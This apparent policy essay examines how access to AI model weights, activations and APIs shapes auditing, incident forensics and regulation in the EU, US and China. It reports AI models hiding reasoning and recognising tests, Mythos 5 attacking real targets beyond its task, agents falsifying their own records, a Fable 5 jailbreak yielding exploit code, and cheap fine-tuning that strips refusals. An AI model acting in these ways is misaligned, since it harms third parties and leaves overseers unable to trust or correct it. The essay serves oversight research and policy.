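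The successful black-box methods also need unusual access, namely control over the format of the conversation or the first words of the answer. Hosts are withdrawing some of this control, as Google has with its newest Gemini models. An outside auditor with an ordinary account could therefore lose one of the best methods in the experiment even if the rules on access to weights stayed the same.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases about race, gender or age in models that answer clinical questions, then tested whether an AI auditor could find them. The auditor's success without white-box tools had a correlation of 0.79 with how often a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning. Black-box audits may do well at present largely because models still write down much of what influences them.

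### When the model suspects a test

Models' written reasoning may become less useful for monitoring them. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI has tracked several properties that make models easier to monitor, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many are weakening, some faster than they expected.

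Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model that can deceive and can recognise tests may behave well until it is released.

A simple calculation shows how much evidence this could cost. Suppose evaluators run 500 tests (an invented number) and see no bad behaviour. If the model acts the same everywhere, they can be 95% confident that its true rate of bad behaviour in such situations is below about 0.6%:

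$$1-0.05^{1/500}\approx 0.006$$

If they trust only the 4% of runs in which the model didn't raise the possibility of a test, they have 20 runs, and the limit rises to about 14%:

$$1-0.05^{1/20}\approx 0.14$$

That is the pessimistic reading. A model that considers it might be in a test isn't necessarily sure of it, and may behave the same way regardless. The 96% figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 was pretending, but it makes a clean result weaker evidence of how the model acts when it doesn't suspect a test.

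In July 2026, UK AISI tested the hacking skills of the earlier Mythos 5 with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI's researchers then rebuilt the situation as a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

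They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that the situation isn't real. This seems right, because a model that concludes on bad grounds that nobody will get hurt could do the same after release. The finding also means investigators can't take a model's written reasons at face value, so a second source of evidence is more valuable.

### Reading activations

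Activations could be that source. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic describe a method that turns them into ordinary sentences. It uses two further models. One takes an activation $h$ and writes a description, $V(h)$. The other reads only the description and tries to rebuild the original numbers, $R(V(h))$. In simplified form, training makes the difference between the two as small as possible:

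$$L=\lVert h-R(V(h))\rVert^2$$

The second model can't rebuild the activation well if the description leaves out something important, so training favours informative descriptions. Anthropic's auditors used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't write this in its reasoning, so someone who read only the reasoning would have missed them.

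AI agents given the method's descriptions outperformed the alternatives when investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without its training data. This is better evidence for the value of internals than the hidden-objective game, where the winning teams had access to both internals and training data.

But the training doesn't reward descriptions for being true or even readable. The two models could in principle develop an encoding that people can't read, or add plausible details that don't hurt the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings with other methods for this reason. An external evaluator would also struggle to build the tool alone, because both models start as copies of the one under study. An evaluator who receives only the finished descriptions has to trust that the developer's tool produced them accurately.

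Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full account of how a neural network works. The team found this difficult, and on 3 December 2026 Lindsey announced that it had moved towards work likely to help safety within 6 to 18 months. Tools that translate activations into text are now the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on its products, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, and wrote that most existing techniques work poorly on large models doing long tasks in complex environments.

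A monitor can be accurate and still be a poor primary defence. Suppose a company's models carry out a million tasks a day, ten of them dangerous, and a monitor catches 90% of the dangerous tasks while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest (these figures are invented). It raises about 1,009 alarms a day, of which nine are real. Suppose the company then checks those alarms with a separate monitor that reads the model's actions, and this one also catches 90% of dangerous tasks and clears 99% of the false alarms. About 18 alarms remain, eight of them real. The two monitors together are far more useful than either alone, provided they don't make the same mistakes.

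For now, then, internal access improves control mainly as a supplement, and customers of a hosted model have to leave it to the host.

### How much research has needed the weights

Most people who develop these methods need a model whose weights they can access. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a CSET study, reviewed about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mention well-known open models in their titles or abstracts. It found 258 that used a model in a way that required its weights. Of these, 67% fine-tuned a model, 27% examined its internals and 27% compressed it to run on less hardware, with many papers doing more than one.

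They also looked at 137 papers that used closed models, almost all of which only sent prompts. None of the papers on GPT-4 or Claude 3 in the original sample fine-tuned the model. The researchers had to search separately for examples of fine-tuning and found eight, all using GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

The team chose papers that mention open models and left out those that only prompted the models, so these figures don't mean that about half of AI research needs weights. They also don't measure whether the work made AI safer, and much of it adapted models to chemistry, medicine or Chinese. But about 70 papers examined a model's internals, and few of them would have been possible through a commercial API.

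The open models in the study mostly had between 7 and 70 billion weights, and none came with its training data. Academic researchers have therefore learned to audit models that are smaller and often older than the ones that worry regulators most. Better open models or deeper access to closed ones would narrow this gap.

### Deep access without a copy

An evaluator can study a model's internals without getting a copy of the weights if the developer runs the evaluator's programs on its own machines, as NDIF does with open models. In one version that Casper and colleagues describe, evaluators have free access to a mock model, and once their test works on it, they submit the test for the developer to run on the real model.

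The difficulty is deciding what the service may send back. Suppose one layer multiplies its input $x$ by a table of weights $W$ with 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns. An evaluator who sees both the input and the result for 8,000 suitable tokens, roughly a dozen pages of text, can put the inputs side by side in a table $X$, do the same with the results in $Y$, and solve for the weights:

$$Y=WX \quad\Rightarrow\quad W=YX^{-1}$$

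Rounding would make this less exact, but keeping the file on the developer's server clearly isn't enough to prevent leaks. Output scores also leak information. A model computes its scores for perhaps 100,000 possible tokens from a much shorter list of activations, and anyone who collects enough complete sets of scores can work out the list's length. A developer can reduce these leaks by returning a probe's result instead of the raw activations, or by limiting how many values an evaluator may collect. Either restriction also rules out some legitimate tests, so Casper and colleagues want a way to settle disputes over particular requests.

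Evaluators can avoid most of these limits by working at the developer's offices on machines they can't copy data from. Other industries accept the cost of such visits. Casper and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries, and financial auditors, who see confidential accounts under contracts and laws that punish leaks and conflicts of interest.

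Giving evaluators access carries risks besides theft of the weights. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator could misuse a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, for example to plan a cyberattack, or leak a list of prompts that get past a company's filters. Evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Developers also have to assign staff to supervise evaluators' access, often in the busiest weeks before a release. Encryption methods that would let someone test a model without seeing it are still too slow or awkward for large models.

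Charnock and colleagues nevertheless think that developers could offer AL2 today, with safeguards common in other industries. Their case is fairly strong, since companies have already offered most parts of AL2 separately. AL3 carries more risk, but far less than publishing the weights, because only a few dozen vetted people would have access for several weeks and the developer could record everything they did. Casper and colleagues add that a company's own employees may be more likely than auditors to leak information, because competitors regularly try to hire them.

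### What investigators can reach after an incident

Investigators face the same limits as auditors and also lose evidence over time. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* ranks the evidence by how long it lasts. Activations may last less than a second. The full text the model received, including any documents the software added, is lost unless someone logged it. Logs and document stores last longer but change. The weights and training data are the most stable.

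The original developer usually holds the stable evidence, while the firm that first notices the harm has only the records it thought to keep. In the paper's hypothetical case, a financial adviser's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product, and three investigations of the same event reach different conclusions.

| Investigator | Evidence | Conclusion | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
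| Original developer | Weights, training data and settings | Poisoned training examples caused the behaviour | High |
| Firm that used the model | Logs, prompts, documents and records of the assistant's actions | The stored documents alone don't reproduce it, and the policy checks ran as intended | Medium |
| Regulator | Harmful answers and a reported version number | The behaviour was systematic, but its cause is unclear | Low |

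The developer's methods can be wrong too, since tracing a large model's behaviour to particular training examples is approximate. The developer also has both the best evidence and the most to lose from answering honestly.

After the attack on Hugging Face, METR's investigators worked almost entirely from the agents' own records, some of which were falsified. METR couldn't prompt the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's 51-page report for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. Neither report describes anyone examining the model's internals during the attack or afterwards.

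After the Mythos 5 incident, AISI's researchers could at least rerun the model in simulations, while Anthropic did its own investigation and published it the same day. Lindsey counts that work among his team's recent contributions, and writes that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. An outside team with the same access as Anthropic could have checked Anthropic's account of what the model was "thinking", as well as how the model behaved.

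A host can replace a model without notice, so an investigator may test a version that never caused the harm. As a partial remedy, *AI Forensics* proposes a verifiable, dated record linking each output to the exact model, settings and documents used to produce it. The record would help only if the developer also kept the old version in a form that investigators could run.

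## How current law treats access

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI decided how much METR's investigators could see. A developer that sells its models in the European Union can no longer make that decision alone. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to obtain access to models for evaluation and require corrections (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The United States still relies mostly on voluntary arrangements for testing, although in June its Commerce Department used export law to cut off access to two hosted models.

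### The EU's power to demand access

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has separate rules for "general-purpose AI models", the large models that other companies build on. Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate a model when documents from its provider (whoever puts it on the market) don't settle whether the provider is following the rules, or when the Commission is investigating large-scale risks. The article mentions APIs and source code but is vague about other kinds of access.

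The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, is much more specific. It lets officials ask for the weights, the source code, access to the machines that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs, which presumably covers activations. They can also ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. This goes at least as far as AL3, the deepest level that Charnock and colleagues proposed for external evaluators.

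Each demand must specify what access the provider has to give, how and by when, and must suit the purpose of the evaluation. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. This stops the company from learning the test questions and training its next model on them. It also removes a record that could help trace a leak, so the security of the evaluators' computers matters more.

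The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. It must consider whether an expert has had contracts with the provider, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. This is sensible but could be awkward in practice, because the organisations with the most experience of testing leading models got much of it by working with the companies that make them.

A provider that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. So far the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the office expects those discussions to intensify. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI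 will have removed GPT-4.1, one of those models, from its own service more than half a year before that deadline.

The Commission can order a provider to recall a model, but recalling published weights stops only new downloads. The July regulation's power to keep a model off the market suits open-weight models better. The Commission can use it in urgent cases, before opening formal proceedings, if it sees a risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests at first sight that the provider has broken the Act.

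### What publishing the weights exempts a developer from

For most models, publishing the weights exempts the provider from some duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how officials interpret this exemption. The provider of a free and open-source model doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies building on the model. If it is based outside the EU, it doesn't have to appoint a representative there either. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data because, the Commission notes, an open release may reveal little about the data.

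The Act's reasoning that published weights already make a model transparent is only partly true. Nobody can reliably work out from the weights how the developer trained and tested the model. The documentation would describe this, so without it, an auditor of an open model lacks some useful "outside-the-box" information.

The exemption also depends on the licence, which must let anyone obtain, use, modify and pass on the model. A research-only licence doesn't qualify, and neither does one that requires large companies to seek separate permission, as Meta's Llama licences have done for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. A provider also can't claim the exemption if it offers the model only on its own website and charges for access or shows advertisements.

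Under the guidelines, developers may check who is downloading a model, provided the checks don't discriminate unfairly. They may also prohibit particular uses that would seriously endanger the public. This second permission is hard to reconcile with another paragraph of the guidelines, which allows almost no restrictions on use beyond requiring users to credit the developer and share under similar terms.

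The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than $10^{25}$ operations. For many language models, the guidelines estimate training compute as

$$C \approx 6PD$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters (for present purposes, the weights) and $D$ is the number of tokens processed in training. Running a model takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token, and training on that token costs about three times as much as running it, which gives the 6. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on roughly 15 trillion tokens, so its training took about $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations, well over the line. A model with 27 billion weights and the same amount of text would need about $2.4 \times 10^{24}$ and could keep the exemption.

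A provider above the threshold can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced. The Commission treats that as a moving standard, so an open model that trails the leading models by several months might have a better case as those models improve, even though it remains just as useful to a criminal. Trained refusals don't count in the provider's favour, because the Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason to exclude a model. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data might count, since it changes what the model can do.

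The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the compute threshold. One of the criteria is reach, which the Act presumes to be high when a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Counting registered users works reasonably well for a hosted model, but someone who downloads a model's weights doesn't have to register with anybody.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

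The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for the modified version. Under the Commission's guidelines, a downstream developer becomes a provider only if its modifications significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission suggests treating a modification as significant if it used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

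Suppose the downstream developer trains all the weights again on new text. The number of weights then cancels out:

$$\frac{6PD_{\text{tuning}}}{6PD_{\text{original}}}>\frac{1}{3} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad D_{\text{tuning}}>\frac{D_{\text{original}}}{3}$$

If the original developer used 15 trillion tokens, the downstream developer would have to use more than 5 trillion, which is far more than almost any fine-tuning job uses.

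Many downstream developers don't know how much compute the original training took and can't estimate it. For them, the guidelines substitute a third of $10^{25}$ if the model poses systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ if it doesn't. Take a firm that tunes a model with 100 billion parameters on 100 million tokens:

$$6\times10^{11}\times10^{8}=6\times10^{19}$$

A third of $10^{25}$ is about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$, roughly 55,000 times as much. If the original model took more than $10^{25}$ operations to train, the main test would set a higher threshold. The table uses the same 100-billion-parameter model and the substitute threshold for systemic risk.

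| Tuning data | Compute | How far below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exchanges of 500 tokens each | $3\times10^{17}$ | About 11 million times |
| 100 million tokens | $6\times10^{19}$ | About 55,000 times |
| 10 billion tokens | $6\times10^{21}$ | About 550 times |
| 5.6 trillion tokens | $3.3\times10^{24}$ | At the threshold |

Pinsent Masons describes an earlier, far stricter proposal, under which a presumption would have applied above a third of $10^{22}$ operations. That would have covered the job with 10 billion tokens, but the job with 100 million would still have been about 55 times too small.

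Changes that affect safety often take very little compute. When O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore dangerous biology knowledge to a model, they used about 0.06% as much text as the original training, roughly 600 times too little to meet the main test. Betley and colleagues used 6,000 programming exchanges to make GPT-4o misbehave. Changing a model's activations while it runs requires no further training. A person who removes every refusal from a downloaded model would almost never become a provider under the compute test.

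Lowering the compute threshold wouldn't solve this, because compute roughly reflects how much work went into a change but is a poor guide to whether the change made the model more dangerous. A threshold low enough to cover fine-tuning on 6,000 bad examples would also cover nearly every company that tunes a model to sort its emails. The firm with the medicines product, which used a thousand exchanges, would have to take on duties written for companies that train models from scratch.

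The guidelines leave some room for judgement because the one-third test is only "indicative". According to Technology's Legal Edge, they call for a case-by-case assessment of what counts as significant. The Commission could probably argue that removing the safeguards from a very capable model changes its systemic risk, even if doing so took very little compute. But it hasn't explicitly stated such a rule, and it describes the present test as mainly forward-looking because few modifications currently meet it.

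Until more modifications reach the Commission's threshold, responsibility stays largely with the original developer. The Commission justifies the threshold partly on the grounds that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how modifications this large will change the risk. That implies the developer should foresee the effects of smaller ones, such as cheap fine-tuning that removes refusals. Expecting this makes sense only before a release, when the developer can still run a worst-case test like OpenAI's for gpt-oss and act on the result.

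The form of access can also determine who counts as the modifier. In a footnote on fine-tuning through an API, the guidelines suggest that control over the weights may be an important factor. A firm that fine-tunes Gemini on Google's servers might therefore not count as the modifier, but it clearly would if it fine-tuned a downloaded copy of Gemma.

### Open weights in American law

In October 2023, President Biden ordered a study of AI models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, reported in July 2024 that there was too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights at that point or to rule out restrictions permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence on the risks, compare it with agreed warning signs, and be ready to act. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

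That same month, the outgoing administration issued an export rule, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, that covered the weights of the most capable closed models but not published weights. The new administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a policy of not enforcing it.

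California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, takes little account of whether a model's weights are public. It applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Those companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they secure unreleased weights against theft or tampering and how they manage risks from using their models internally. Developers that publish their weights are not exempt, but the security requirement has little effect after release.

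SB 53 counts fine-tuning towards its threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, but a company becomes a "frontier developer" only if it used, or intends to use, that much compute itself. Someone who spends a few thousand dollars retraining a downloaded model is not covered, and would not be covered under the EU's one-third test either.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's law more closely. The agreed version also relies on compute and company revenue, and was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Unusually, the bill that legislators first passed would have covered models distilled from a leading model if the computing cost more than $5 million. This would have closed part of the gap in compute thresholds, since distillation can produce a capable model with too little compute to reach them.

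### The directive of 12 June 2026

The US government's most forceful action on access was the June order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whose weights it had never published. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told the company it needed a licence before any foreign person could use either model.

Lutnick sent an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that a particular transaction now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly, for instance to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Commerce had never before used one to stop every foreign national from using an online service.

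The letter cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A section of the export regulations also lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the second ground some factual basis, but finds no precedent for extending it to every foreign person regardless of country.

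Export rules treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. This probably applies when an engineer from abroad works directly with the weights, because the weights are the technology. Whether a company exports a model by answering a prompt is a harder legal question, because the customer sees only the answer.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that the government's reading stretches the export rules considerably. In 2016, Commerce explained that theoretical or potential access to technology isn't a release. Its rules on releases to foreigners in the United States also exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Mayer Brown adds that three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, told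 companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have it.

The government can also argue that a customer who collects millions of answers can distil some of the model's abilities into another model, as Anthropic itself often warns. It could also draw on legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's suggestion that individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contain what someone needs to build a controlled item. That theory would fit an answer containing a working exploit better than one containing basic information about aspirin, but the letter covered the models as a whole.

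This reasoning matters for deeper kinds of access because someone who receives enough raw activations can calculate part of the weights. A host that sends raw activations to a foreign researcher is therefore closer to releasing the technology than one that sends a chat reply. A probe's yes-or-no result reveals much less than raw activations do. Lawyers haven't settled where between the two a release begins, so a company might well refuse an evaluator's request to avoid the legal risk.

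### What ended the ban

The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic tested eight other models on that exploit, and all of them could write the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot's family of open-weight models. If those tests are right, the directive cut off access to a hosted model over a capability that people could already get from a model they could download.

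In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked whether the Commerce Department had compared Fable with other available models, including open-weight ones. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted.

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 again, and did the same for Anthropic's foreign employees. He withdrew all the controls on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of the risks, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, faster reports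 of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

Anthropic could do all this only because it had kept the weights. Legion LegalTech, a legal software company with employees in Canada and one of the customers affected by the dispute, sued on 23 June to have the directive set aside. The withdrawal a week later ended the restriction, but the legal theory behind it was not abandoned.

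Officials still seem to find that theory useful. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and didn't need to. He added that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026).

A presidential order of 2 June set up a process through which a developer can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted early users. The process is formally voluntary, but after June a developer has good reason to worry about what happens if it declines.

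The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed on 29 September, is also voluntary. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. How much the auditors can find will depend heavily on whether they get more access to the models than customers have.

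### Chinese weights and American law

Export law is poorly suited to controlling published weights because the regulations exclude software that its owner has already made widely available. A company can therefore place a model largely outside them by publishing it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work, but only at the right points in the supply chain, such as the chips needed to train a model.

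It is even less useful against weights that come into the country. The ban on Chinese open-weight models that officials reportedly considered in July would have needed a different power, most likely a 2019 executive order on information technology from foreign adversaries. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, that order is a bad fit for the Anthropic directive because the order was aimed at imports. Downloading a Chinese model would be an import.

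But the sanctions law behind that order doesn't let the president block "informational materials", such as books and films. A company could argue that this exemption covers a file of weights, though the argument remains hypothetical because the government reportedly dropped the idea of a ban. A ban would also have needed a way to deal with copies already on American computers.

### Are weights speech?

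A law requiring a licence to publish weights would also face a free-speech objection under the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court considered export rules that stopped a law professor from posting encryption programs online. It held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

Weights are less like speech than source code is, because no person writes them and nobody can learn what the developer thinks by reading them. But researchers publish models so that others can examine and build on their work, and running a model produces text. Even if a court decided that weights were speech, the government could still regulate what they do, as it can with software, if it had an important enough reason and didn't restrict more than it needed to.

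In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question unresolved but thinks any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. For films, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly and a court to review a refusal promptly. A similar system for weights would need clear standards and short deadlines. The June letter would be a poor model for such a system because it was sent in secret and gave Anthropic no details of the government's concern.

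The First Amendment restricts only governments, so it gives researchers no right to make OpenAI publish its weights or keep selling fine-tuning.

### China

China's main regulation on generative AI, from 2023, covers services offered to the public in mainland China. A company that runs a chatbot there has to meet detailed rules on content, but the regulation doesn't cover companies that develop a model without offering it to the Chinese public. Officials can therefore supervise hosted services closely and still let companies release model weights to the rest of the world.

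The Chinese government could stop companies from publishing model weights whenever it chose to, but it evidently didn't consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 dangerous enough to block. In a speech on 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for open source and openness, and his next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable. Some observers took the call for openness as a promise that Chinese companies would keep publishing weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, doubts this and concludes that the government wants both openness and control but hasn't decided how to balance them.

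Webster thinks the open releases win China customers and goodwill abroad. They also suit companies that lack the chips to serve all their users themselves. He doesn't expect fear of dissidents to end the releases, because the government already watches the platforms dissidents would need to reach many people. He thinks a serious cyber threat to Chinese interests is a more plausible reason. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and it roughly matches Mythos 5 at hacking, so even that level of ability doesn't seem to have been enough to end the releases.

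### Trigger, exemption or enforcement power

The table shows what makes each set of rules apply and what part access plays in it.

| Rules | What makes them apply | Role of access |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most general-purpose models | Putting the model on the EU market, by API or download | **Exemption** from some documentation for published weights |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Presumed above $10^{25}$ operations | **Enforcement power** to inspect weights and internals; no open-source exemption |
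| California's SB 53 | $10^{26}$ operations, plus revenue for the main duties | Neither trigger nor exemption; large developers must explain how they secure unreleased weights |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Compute and revenue | Neither trigger nor exemption |
| US directive of June 2026, withdrawn | Foreign use of two hosted models | **Trigger** |
| US export regulations in general | Sending a controlled item abroad or releasing it to a foreigner | **Exemption** for published software |
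| China's 2023 regulation | Offering a service to the public in mainland China | **Trigger** for public services |

None of these rules gives a developer an extra duty just for publishing weights, although publishing them is the one access decision it can't reverse. The EU's duty to assess systemic risk comes closest, since the provider of a very capable model has to consider what people will do with it after downloading it. The Commission's urgent powers could keep such a model off the European market, but a developer outside the EU could still post the weights online.

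## How access levels could be written into rules

Several groups of researchers have proposed rules that would tie a developer's duties to the access it gives. Some proposals specify who may have which kind of access to a model. Others specify who must do the safety work once people modify the model, which is just as important when thousands of firms adapt it.

### Who gets which access

In 2023, the Institute for Security and Technology rated seven levels of access against six kinds of risk, using published research, interviews and the judgement of a working group. The table shows its ratings for three of the risks.

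| Level of access | Malicious use | Reinforcing bias | Loss of human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside access | Low | Medium-high | Low |
| Technical paper only | Low | Low | Low |
| Ordinary API | Low-medium | High | Low |
| API with a view of some components | Medium | Medium-high | Low |
| Download after registration | Medium-high | Medium | Medium |
| Download by anyone | Medium-high | Medium | Medium-high |
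| All components published | High | Medium | High |

The risk of misuse rises with access, but bias gets its worst rating at the ordinary API level, because a popular hosted model can pass its biases on to millions of people who can't examine it. A law that became stricter at each level of access would therefore suit the risk of misuse but not the risk of bias.

The ratings are too rough to serve as a legal test. The ratings for human oversight are the working group's best guess, since it knew of no studies. The low rating for models without outside access looks optimistic now that OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. The ratings also ignore capability, so a model that recognises crop diseases and one of the strongest models in the world would both count as high-risk if their developers published everything.

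*AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedures for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) proposes that companies fill in a grid for every model. The rows are four groups of users (governments, trusted auditors, researchers and the public), and the columns are four kinds of access (chat, an ordinary API, a fine-tuning API and a download). For each of the 16 combinations, the company would record whether the evidence shows that access would be safe and useful, suggests that it would do more harm than good, or is insufficient to judge. The company would also commit in advance to the conditions under which it would widen or withdraw each kind of access.

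A company could use the grid to let auditors fine-tune a model while the public can only chat with it. But the company fills in the grid itself, and Kembery and Reed acknowledge that the company may prefer whatever access attracts paying customers, even if that access also helps criminals.

Toh and Jain would give the decision to regulators or national safety institutes. They sort AI systems into three tiers. Anyone may download a system in the lowest tier. In the middle tier, users have to register and identify themselves as capability rises. Only vetted organisations may use the top tier, and nobody may download it. Four properties each point to a tier, and the highest result counts:

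$$\text{tier}=\max(\text{capability},\ \text{autonomy},\ \text{field},\ \text{use and safety})$$

A developer therefore can't get a dangerous model into the lowest tier by calling it educational. But the formula also puts harmless models in higher tiers. A system offered for operational use in aviation goes into the top tier, so nobody could download even a small model that sorts an airline's maintenance reports.

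*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes less intervention. It expects open release to remain appropriate for most models. When a leading model exceeds a safety threshold but would clearly benefit science, credentialed researchers could download it after checks like those UK Biobank uses for access to its health data. Other people could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that doesn't give them the weights. The sandbox seems the better half of this proposal because downloaded weights can leak, as those of Meta's first LLaMA model quickly did. The paper also accepts that some future models may have no safe form of open release.

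### Who does the work

Williams and colleagues consider whether the law should put duties on downstream developers, original developers, or neither. They recommend voluntary guidance for both groups now. They also recommend that legislators require original developers to account for what others might do to their models, when they regulate those developers. They would add duties for downstream developers later, if harm from modified models continued.

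They sketch a test for that last stage. It would cover a downstream developer only if the law already applied to the original model and the developer either had knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards or had some other reason to think its changes could create an unacceptable risk. Such reasons would include a warning from the original developer or a large improvement in a dangerous skill. The downstream developer would then have to register and show either that the risk was still acceptable or that it had dealt with the risk.

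This would cover someone who uses little compute to train the refusals out of a leading model, a case the EU's one-third compute test misses. It wouldn't cover the medicines firm if its fine-tuning weakened a safeguard without the firm knowing.

In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose keeping the one-third test and adding "consequence scanning", a structured check of whom a change could harm and how, so that the rules also cover accidents. Either test could bring a modified model under the law. Connecting a model to a nuclear regulator's files might do so even though it uses no training compute, while connecting it to an ordinary company archive rarely would.

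Hacker and Holweg would run the same tests on the original and modified models to settle who is responsible for a fault. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a modified chatbot that assesses customers for car insurance treats one group unfairly in 30 of 1,000 test cases, and the original model does so in two. The company that modified the model would be responsible for most of the problem. If both models treated the group unfairly in 30 cases, the original developer would be responsible.

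Comparing the original model with the fine-tuned one is sensible, but it can lead to the wrong company being blamed when the original safeguard was fragile. If harmless fine-tuning undid circuit breaking, for example, the original model would pass and the tuned model would fail, so the firm that tuned it would be blamed despite having done nothing unreasonable. Original developers should therefore also have to test how ordinary fine-tuning affects their safeguards and tell their customers the results.

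The comparison requires a copy of the original model, which a host may have replaced. Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary repository of unmodified models. If a developer didn't deposit its model, courts would presume that a fault came from the original model until the developer showed otherwise. Storing the leading companies' weights in one place would attract thieves, so a developer could instead show its evidence to a neutral third party.

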